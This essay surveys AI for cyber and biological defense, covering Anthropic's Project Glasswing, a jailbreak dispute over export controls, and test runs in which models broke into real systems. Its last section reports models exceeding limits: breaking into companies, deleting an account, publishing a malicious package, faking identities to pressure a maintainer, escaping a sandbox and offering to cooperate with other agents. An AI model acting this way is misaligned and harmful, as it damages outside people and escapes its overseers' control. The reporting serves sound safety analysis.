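# How AI built for defense could create new catastrophic risks

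## How a defense can become a danger

Governments and companies increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) to find software flaws before criminals do, watch networks for intruders, help design vaccines and search data for signs of an attack. Supporters of this defensive build-out (the large-scale development and deployment of AI to prevent, detect or limit attacks and disasters) hope it will make engineered pandemics, crippling cyberattacks and AI takeovers less likely. But it could also cause a catastrophe. A system powerful enough to hold off a capable attacker may do harm if it malfunctions, if its owners abuse it, or if other countries arm themselves in response.

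### What strong defenses might achieve

Defense often works without anyone knowing who the attacker is. An air filter removes a virus whether it arose in nature or came from a terrorist, a state's weapons program or an AI acting against its makers' wishes. Repairing a software flaw likewise stops any attacker from using it. So a society that invested enough in defense might block many routes to catastrophe without having to predict which one it would face.

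Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and author of a program for decentralized defense called d/acc, holds close to the strongest form of this hope. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) disputes a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published that April. In the scenario's worse ending, a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than people at nearly everything) releases a dozen slow-acting biological weapons in major cities in 2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin objects that the scenario lets the attacker's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defenses stay roughly the same.

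Buterin guesses that by then, better indoor air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, immediate testing by three and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together, these would cut it by a factor of 18, near the top of his overall range of 10 to 20, and he thinks that would stop even measles. By the usual textbook estimate, one measles case infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an eighteenfold cut would just about halt the disease, but a tenfold cut would not be enough. In software, he expects that developers with good bug-finding AI will eventually catch dangerous flaws before release, though he admits this is more optimistic than most experts' view. To counter manipulation, he proposes AI assistants that run on a person's own device and work only for that person. These defenses don't have to be perfect, because a good chance that an attack would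 partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already holds a comfortable position in the world.

Some early evidence is hopeful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's Big Sleep, an AI tool for finding unknown software flaws, which reportedly foiled a real attempt to exploit one in 2025. But the report also found little concrete evidence of how well measures to make society more resilient protect against AI risks in general.

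These defenses may be technically possible and still fail because of the AIs that build and run them. In a comment under *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo told Buterin that he would agree about some of the defenses if an aligned superintelligence, one that shared its developers' aims, were competing with the misaligned ones. His objection is about a world without one. Another commenter pointed out that AI would be producing the defenses. If a defense stood in the way of a takeover, the AIs could fail to deliver it or deliver a poor version. Having hundreds of AI companies might not help much if they all trained their systems by similar methods on similar data.

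### What is doing the defending

Most of the systems at issue rest on a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs, such as text into more text. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or changing settings, to complete a task. The difference matters for defense because an agent with the right passwords can log in and reconfigure the firewalls on ten thousand machines, while a chatbot can only explain how to do it.

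An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways this happens. Developers may specify an objective that only approximates what they want. Or the objective may be fine, but the system learns a different goal that happened to fit its training and keeps pursuing it in situations where it no longer fits. An agent rewarded in training for reducing the number of alerts on a network could learn to remove threats or to switch off the alerts, and the two might look the same during training.

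Hijacking happens when an outsider takes control of what an AI system does, for example by hiding instructions in text the system reads. This can happen even if the developers did a decent job of setting the system's goals. A defensive agent is hard to protect from hijacking because its job requires it to read hostile material, such as suspicious emails, malicious code and the traces an intruder leaves.

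To limit these risks, developers use training, filters and access rules to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. These safeguards are harder to apply to defensive work because many of the skills involved are dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and attack. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that tools for detecting software flaws may also help an attacker find and exploit them. A safeguard strict enough to stop every attacker would also block many of the people trying to fix software flaws.

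### Three routes from protection to catastrophe

An AI agent with authority to disconnect infected computers across a country's hospitals might disconnect thousands of healthy ones, because it has misjudged its task or because an attacker has planted a command in a file it reads. Buterin warns that a powerful AI could also subvert top-down defenses and use them for its own attack. The more a defensive system can reach, the more damage it can do in these cases. If many operators depend on the same model or supplier, one fault can disable all their defenses at once.

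A defensive system can also work exactly as designed while the people who control it turn it on those it was supposed to protect. *Beyond Defensive Technology* imagines a dictator who monitors the internet with AI models that dissidents cannot trick or divert. The dictator is protected by research on robustness, a standard part of AI safety that tries to make models resist prompts that get around their safeguards. The essay argues that defensive technologies preserve the status quo, and whether that is good depends on the status quo. It calls the example slightly contrived and judges most defensive technologies beneficial on the whole. But this kind of misuse does not depend on unusual assumptions. Bengio and colleagues note that systems that help a government analyze vast streams of data could also enable surveillance and social control. Better alignment would not obviously help if it means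 that the system does what its controllers want.

Third, a defense can become dangerous when rivals see it as a threat and race to match it. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Claude Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone.

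A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. Limiting a dangerous tool to a few trusted holders leaves fewer places where it can be stolen or hijacked, but it also gives those holders more power over everyone else and gives their rivals more reason to worry. Sharing the tool widely reduces that power and worry but creates more places where it can be stolen or hijacked.

### The offense-defense balance

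People who favor defensive technology often say that it shifts the offense-defense balance, a term from the study of war. Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines the balance for territory as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take land, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. More generally, it is the attacker's cost of achieving an aim divided by the defender's cost of preventing it. The balance favors defense when this ratio is above one and offense when it is below one.

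The balance between attack and defense can depend on what the attacker wants, as an example with two invented countries shows. Countryland, which lies on open plains, wants half of mountainous Nationplace. The mountains make attack expensive, so Countryland would have to spend three times what Nationplace spends on stopping it, a balance of 3:1. If Countryland wanted the whole country instead, the balance might fall to 1:1 even with the same weapons and terrain, because Nationplace's small population would have to spread itself thinly to defend everything.

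Nationplace might also attack Countryland, and that conflict has a balance of its own. Countryland is exposed, and Nationplace has built its army for attack, so here the attacker spends one for every six the defender must spend: 1:6. When either side might strike first, both figures matter, and multiplying them gives the compound balance:

3/1 × 1/6 = 3/6 = 1/2

The result is below one, which favors offense for both countries. Attacking costs Countryland three times what it costs Nationplace to resist, but defending costs Countryland six times what it costs Nationplace to attack. Nationplace therefore has a threefold advantage when it defends and a sixfold advantage when it attacks. Each country does relatively better by attacking, even though one of the two balances, taken alone, appears to favor defense.

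Now Countryland fortifies its border, and the cost of attacking it rises to equal the cost of defending it.

| | Before the fortifications | After |
|---|---|---|
| Countryland attacks Nationplace | 3:1 | 3:1 |
| Nationplace attacks Countryland | 1:6 | 1:1 |
| Compound balance | 1:2 | 3:1 |
| Relative advantage for both sides | Attack | Defense |

So far this is a success for defensive technology, though the ratios cover only cost, not what each side hopes to gain or whether either government wants a war. But a third country, Stateground, has a secret stock of contagious biological weapons. It has never used them on Countryland for fear that the disease would spread back across the border, and Countryland's new walls remove that fear. If the compound balance between Stateground and Countryland drops to, say, 1:50, the geometric mean of the two compound balances is √(3 × 0.02), or about 0.24,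 roughly 1:4 in favor of offense. There is no agreed way to combine balances across conflicts, and another rule would give a different number. The walls would still have raised the risk of a biological war worse than the war they made less likely.

This is why the offense-defense balance is a property of a particular conflict, with particular parties, aims and geography, and not of a technology such as a wall or an AI model that finds software flaws. The balance also depends on how much the two sides invest. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modeled ground invasions and cyberattacks and found that, in both, growing investment on both sides favors offense while the amounts are low enough and defense once they are high enough. When both sides have searched a program only a little, for example, the attacker will probably find some flaw that the defender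 missed, but by the time both have searched it exhaustively, the defender has found nearly everything the attacker could. If this is right, Buterin may be correct about where cybersecurity ends up, but attackers could still have the advantage for a time before then.

### The security dilemma

Even a state that wants only to be safe can set off an arms race. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the standard account, in which many of the things a state does to make itself more secure make other states less secure. Jervis contrasted this with ordinary life, where a person can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone but burglars. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, whatever the British intended. When Germany built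 up its own fleet before the First World War, Britain concluded that the fleet could only be meant for attack, and often overlooked that British ships had long been able to threaten German colonies and trade.

An AI model that finds software flaws is more like the navy than the window bars, because its owner can exploit a flaw as easily as fix it. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to Chinese infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen pointed to what the models could do and did not allege that anyone had used either against China. Their capability alone was enough to cause alarm, much as Jervis would expect. However, Zhou's company sells cybersecurity and has an interest in a Chinese rival to Mythos, and a spy chief has his own reasons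 to stress foreign threats. Their statements show that influential people in China describe the American models in arms-race terms, but a Chinese program begun in response would be stronger evidence.

Jervis thought some kinds of protection ease the dilemma. States that can survive a surprise or a broken agreement can wait instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign of menace. The protection that helps is mostly passive and hard to use against anyone else, whereas a state that is safe because it is stronger than its neighbors still frightens them. Buterin similarly prefers defenses that "armor the sheep" to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". Air filters and repaired software are examples of the first kind, and universal surveillance is an example of the second. Even passive protection carries some risk. *Beyond Defensive Technology* points out that a country with better bunkers may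 be readier to start a war, or may provoke an enemy into attacking first.

### What to ask of a particular defense

If no technology is defensive in itself, we have to assess each system in its setting, starting with the capability and access it needs. A program that reports suspicious traffic needs to read the network, while one that repairs the network needs permission to change it. A hijacker can exploit any permission a program has, and the program can misuse it by mistake. The next question is who commands the system: who can give it orders, who can refuse or stop it, and whether the people it protects have any say.

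The danger also depends on what happens when the system breaks or does the wrong thing, and on whether anyone can undo the damage. A failed air filter leaves people about as well off as they were without it, but a failed AI agent with control of a power grid may leave them much worse off, particularly if the engineers who used to run the grid have gone. Operators can restore a wiped computer if they kept an offline backup, but nobody can recall a stolen model or the design of a pathogen once copies are in circulation.

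The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened without the defense. Bengio and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean how much releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If criminals would have had an equally good hacking tool within three months, a company that gives one to defenders now has added little danger and may have prevented a lot. If nobody else was close to building one, the company may have created the threat it is defending against. Nobody can observe the alternative, so the answer is always partly a guess, and the case for building dangerous AI first to defend against it depends on that guess more than on anything else.

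## Project Glasswing: giving defenders a powerful hacking model first

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had trained an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company withheld the model from general release and gave access to a group of organizations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws in that software before anyone else had a comparable tool. The program, Project Glasswing, is an example of vetted access, which means giving a dangerous capability only to approved users, usually defenders, before or instead of releasing it to everyone.

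The case for giving defenders the model first depends on timing. Anthropic expected other companies to build similar models soon and feared that some would release theirs without safeguards. Defenders who started early could fix the worst flaws before that happened. But this works only if they can fix flaws fast enough and the program doesn't give attackers something worth stealing in the meantime.

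### How the program works

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 partners: the cloud and software companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the device and chip makers Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to groups working on the security of open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain.

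A partner runs the model on its own code. The model reports suspected flaws and often writes an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to break in. A working exploit is good evidence that the flaw is real. Anthropic says the model did nearly all of this without human guidance. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, it found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine just by connecting to it. In the video software FFmpeg, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The partner's engineers then check the findings and write patches to remove the flaws.

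Anthropic scans open-source projects itself. It passes suspected flaws to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each one, rate its severity and write a report for the project's maintainers. Details normally stay secret for 90 days after discovery, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner, so that users have time to update. Until then, Anthropic publishes only a hash of each finding, a string of characters computed from the full description. The hash does not reveal the flaw, but once the description is public, anyone can recompute the hash and check that the company has not changed its account.

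### Finding became easier than fixing

In its first update, Anthropic reported that by May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the two most serious grades. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

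The totals have grown since. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that its partners found between April and July, and another 5,500 from its own open-source scanning up to October. More than 33,000 of these were of high or critical severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because only some partners answered its survey. Outsiders can't easily check the partners' figures, which count flaws whether or not they have been fixed.

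The open-source work is easier to track because Anthropic publishes figures for each stage. By May, Mythos Preview had flagged 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 projects and estimated that 6,202 were high or critical. Human experts had checked 1,752 of those and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) to be as serious as the model had rated them. If the rest were confirmed at the same rate, the scan would already have found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

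A public dashboard that Anthropic maintains gives the position on November 2, for flaws of every severity:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
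| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Some of the gap exists because many of the reports were recent. Maintainers also sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, which makes patches easy to miss. But Anthropic concedes that there are too few people to check and repair flaws. Some maintainers were already struggling with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and a few asked the company to slow down.

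Fixing flaws is slower than finding them because it depends on people who know the program. Anthropic can search a thousand projects at once by paying for more computing, but for each flaw, someone has to understand the report, change the code without breaking anything else, test the result and release it. For serious flaws this took two weeks on average. Then millions of users may have to install the update. Companies repairing their own code move faster. Customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a company's code and suggests fixes, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. AI can also write patches for volunteers, but The Hacker News cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that these patches can introduce new flaws.

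This complicates the hopeful result from Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which defenders gain the advantage once both sides have searched a program thoroughly. Attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed.

### A list worth stealing

An attacker who stole a list of unpatched flaws would be spared the hardest part of the work, which is finding them. Each flaw may give the attacker access to every computer that runs the affected software, and users cannot install a patch that doesn't exist. The attacker could also wait and use many of the flaws at once. A smaller leak did great damage in 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had reportedly built. One of the tools exploited a flaw in Windows, and attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world, disrupting British hospitals.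 Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organizations had not installed it.

On November 2, maintainers had reports from Glasswing of about 4,460 flaws for which Anthropic knew of no patch. The outside firms had also confirmed thousands of findings that had not yet led to a report. Some of those duplicate known problems, but Anthropic says many are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Anthropic, a security firm and a maintainer may each hold a copy of a flaw's details, and a thief needs only one of them. Publishing hashes keeps the flaws out of public view but does not protect the underlying files.

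On the other hand, the flaws were there before Anthropic looked. An attacker with an equally good model could find many of them without stealing the list. So the list is most dangerous while such models are rare, which is also when the defenders' head start is most useful.

The program's best-known critic, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, doubts that it has found much of importance. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026, and found that attackers had used only two. It also counted just 217 fixes, up from 202 in September, when he published *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). The figure of 202 made the headlines in the trade press, including in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security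 Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

Garrity's figure of 217 is the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger of hashes, while the dashboard for the same day shows 629 patches. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the roughly 1,650 duplicates don't support Garrity's suggestion that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic withholds them.

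His point about quality is better supported. Anthropic's 94.2% rate of "true positives" includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. When Anthropic began offering unreviewed reports to projects that wanted them, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as low severity, and had yet to decide on nine. One project is a small sample, but it suggests that sending reports straight to maintainers shifts much of the checking to the people with the least time for it.

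### How long the head start lasted

The launch partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April 7 announcement. Only 23 days later, on April 30, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company in two of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for Mythos Preview. No model before these two had completed it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* notes that the simulated network had no active defenses. Neither result therefore shows that the models could break into a well-guarded company.

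In mid-May, Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available, not reserved for defenders. He also linked to an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well when the user gave it more help. On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 has safeguards that block most hacking work, but it is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview.

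This was very little time compared with the usual disclosure period. A flaw that Anthropic found on launch day could have stayed unpatched and secret until July 6, more than nine weeks after the British tests showed that a competitor had nearly caught up.

But the public versions had guardrails. OpenAI offered vetted defenders a separate GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, so an attacker using the ordinary model would have had to get around its restrictions. A model with no restrictions is more dangerous, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Defenders' head start over ordinary criminals may therefore have lasted much longer than three weeks, depending on how well the safeguards held.

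A short lead also weakens the objection that Anthropic created a new danger by building the model. If OpenAI was a few weeks behind, and if these skills emerge as a by-product of better programming and autonomy, as the AI Security Institute believes, then the world would soon have faced the same danger anyway. In that case, what the International AI Safety Report calls the marginal risk was small. But competition among these companies may still have brought the capability forward for all of them.

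### Two results in cryptography

Anthropic also tested Mythos Preview on cryptography. HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and experts had examined it for two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Each bit of key strength doubles the work of an attack, so halving the strength reduces the work by far more than half. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing.

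HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed it, so no users had to install updates. If a hostile intelligence service had found the weakness first, it could have kept it secret and waited for governments and companies to adopt the standard. The early withdrawal is about the best outcome we could hope for from vetted access, and it came from using the model before anyone deployed the flawed design.

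On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. An unreleased Claude model produced the results, and the proofs are machine-checked. Three papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth gives a quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems with extra structure, and its running time grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve but advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards. The US standards agency, NIST, said on December 3 that it remained confident in them.

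Publishing an attack lets cryptographers strengthen or replace a system before someone finds a better attack, but it also gives hostile researchers a starting point. With HAWK, the defenders could respond in a day. Replacing a standard built into browsers, phones and government networks would take years, so a similar attack on one could be much more dangerous.

### Who chooses the defenders

Anthropic decided who got Mythos Preview. In June, it said it chose organizations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and it estimated that a major attack on most of the partners added that month could affect more than 100 million people. Applicants also had to meet its security requirements. These criteria are sensible, but the first group was largely big American technology companies, several of which sell security products. Anthropic acknowledged that power, water, healthcare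 and communications were not well represented until June 2, when it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access in that expansion, about eight weeks after the launch.

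Organizations spent those two months lobbying Anthropic to let them in. OpenAI vets its users in a similar way, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the two companies therefore help decide which security firms and researchers can compete. Both companies profit from the arrangement. A small hospital with no access still benefits when Microsoft repairs Windows, but it has no say in which software gets attention first. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work.

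Foreign governments have more reason to worry. The launch announcement described Mythos Preview's abilities as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology." Chinese officials who already saw the model as a threat would not find that reassuring, even if every partner used it only to fix software.

Access has widened since. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described letting customers receive Mythos 5's results, such as a suggested patch, without letting them give the model instructions. That makes it harder to use the model for other purposes, but a list of flaws in widely used open-source code would help an attacker as much as a defender, so Anthropic still has to check what people scan. In the same announcement, Anthropic also set up a fund of $35 million in credits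 for patching and securing open-source software.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) then introduced three levels of access in October. Defense Access covers jobs such as analyzing malware, Red Team Access adds authorized attacks on a client's systems, and Specialized Access, which Glasswing members receive, has the fewest safeguards. Anthropic's current rules let individuals, such as independent researchers, apply for the lowest level. The Hacker News reports results for Claude Opus 5.5, a less capable model than Mythos, on 50 hacking tasks. The model's safeguards blocked all 50 tasks for users without approval, 46 for those with Defense Access, and none for those with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. Preventing harm at that level therefore depends almost entirely on choosing honest users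 and noticing when someone misuses or steals an account.

### The US government turns the models off

On June 12, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it cut off every user. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* described the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

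The concern was a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing launch partners, had persuaded Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. InfoQ (2026) cites reporting that Amazon's security team alerted the White House. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that weaker public models could do the same. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak added very little danger. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and it admits that someone will probably find a more serious jailbreak eventually.

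The dispute ended within three weeks. On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners," Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organizations. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still working with officials to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune.

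The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the US lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about jailbreaks and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts more harmless programming work. Finally, it agreed to take part in a federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. If the clearinghouse receives details of unpatched flaws, agencies that hack foreign systems will have a reason to want some of them left unpatched.

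So either Anthropic or the US government could switch off this defense. Anthropic controls access from day to day, and the government can override it in an evening. The government's power is a check on the company, which people who fear a private monopoly over hacking tools may welcome. But it gives no say to a European utility or hospital that depends on the model, and nothing in the episode showed that such users could appeal. The episode also illustrates shared failure, in which one fault disables many defenses that rely on the same supplier, although here the cause was a legal order. The damage was limited because the order did not cover Anthropic's other models and lasted less than three weeks, but an organization that had replaced its security staff with Mythos 5 would have fared worse.

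Anthropic argued that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. That seems a reasonable lesson, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in limiting the government's discretion over its products.

### No wave of attacks yet

The alternatives to vetted access also carry serious risks. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, attackers would have had it on the same day as the maintainers of OpenBSD and Firefox. If it had withheld the model entirely, the software flaws would have remained, and OpenAI's model would have arrived within weeks anyway. Sharing it with defenders first revealed thousands of flaws to people who could fix them, and Mozilla's 271 repairs show that a well-staffed organization can benefit from even a short head start. OpenAI has since applied the approach to biology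 with a model called GPT-Rosalind.

Events up to the autumn were also encouraging. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Garrity found that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws, which he takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect low exploitation if defenders were fixing the important flaws in time.

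It is hard to know how much credit Glasswing deserves. Attackers may have been slow to adopt the new models, or the safeguards on the public ones may have held them back. Intruders who break in to spy may also go unnoticed for months. The models pose a separate risk, since Mythos models were among those that broke into real systems during security tests (see the next section). The hardest period may not have started when Martin was writing. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview sometime between December 2026 and June 2027. If someone releases one without safeguards while thousands of reported flaws remain unfixed, attackers will be able to use it to find many of those flaws.

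## Break-ins by AI models during cybersecurity tests

Before releasing a model that can find and exploit software flaws, a developer has to measure how well it can attack. So anyone who builds a strong AI defender for computer networks also builds and runs a strong attacker, usually before knowing what it will do. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) all disclosed that models under test had broken into real systems or tried to. The damage was small. How worrying the incidents are depends on how much of the blame belongs to the models rather than to the people who set up the tests.

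### Anthropic's four incidents

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organization's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. After OpenAI disclosed its own incident on July 21, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents, involving six runs.

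That search had overlooked a set of transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in them, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. In September, Anthropic reported that the wider search had found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in all, and nothing else as serious. The search may still have missed something, because Anthropic relied on Claude to recognize its own misbehavior.

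In each case, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But the models could reach the real internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises. They ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's public products, which is normal when testing hacking ability, but they had been through their usual safety training. None of the prompts listed which systems were off limits. The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

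| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up didn't work | Took over a third party's machine and read one person's private information | The model used up its computing budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one | Broke into the real company, copied user data and, in the most aggressive run, deleted a user's account | The company's system stopped responding |
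| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's systems | The model recognized a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The model found a plausible route to the flag that ran through a public software registry | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, and used leaked login details to enter a security company's database | PyPI removed the package within an hour, and the run later timed out |

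Fifteen real systems installed the Mythos 5 package. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies, which routinely install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. The most serious loss was in the Opus 4.7 case, where the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the first three incidents, the models used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords. Even so, the two victims Anthropic had contacted by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

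### The British test

From July 25 to 28, AISI ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. It allowed internet access, because a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions outside the scope of the exercise, in ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in one run. Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

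In the worst incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. It also sent messages designed to make real people, or their AI coding assistants, run harmful code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of July 28 and stopped every run within an hour.

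AISI found no harm, but it concluded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than any technical barrier. It also found that one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same challenge, and that later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. Anthropic's four cases included no such behavior.

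### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI's first incident is the most troubling as a failure of containment. Its models escaped a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that OpenAI later put the number of compromised services at four. The second incident looks more like Anthropic's. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), OpenAI's models received internet access by mistake in a test by Irregular and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional target.

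A Meta model also hacked another company during testing, and ITPro traced that case to misconfigurations at Irregular as well. If so, weaknesses at one small supplier exposed outsiders to hacking by models from three large developers. In September, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's model had done much the same.

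### Human error or misalignment?

Some security experts saw these break-ins mainly as human failures. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, described OpenAI's case as more about containment than an attacker, and thought the same lessons applied to Anthropic's. In its first account, Anthropic largely agreed, blaming the test setup more than the models, which had arguably been reasonable to think everything they encountered was simulated.

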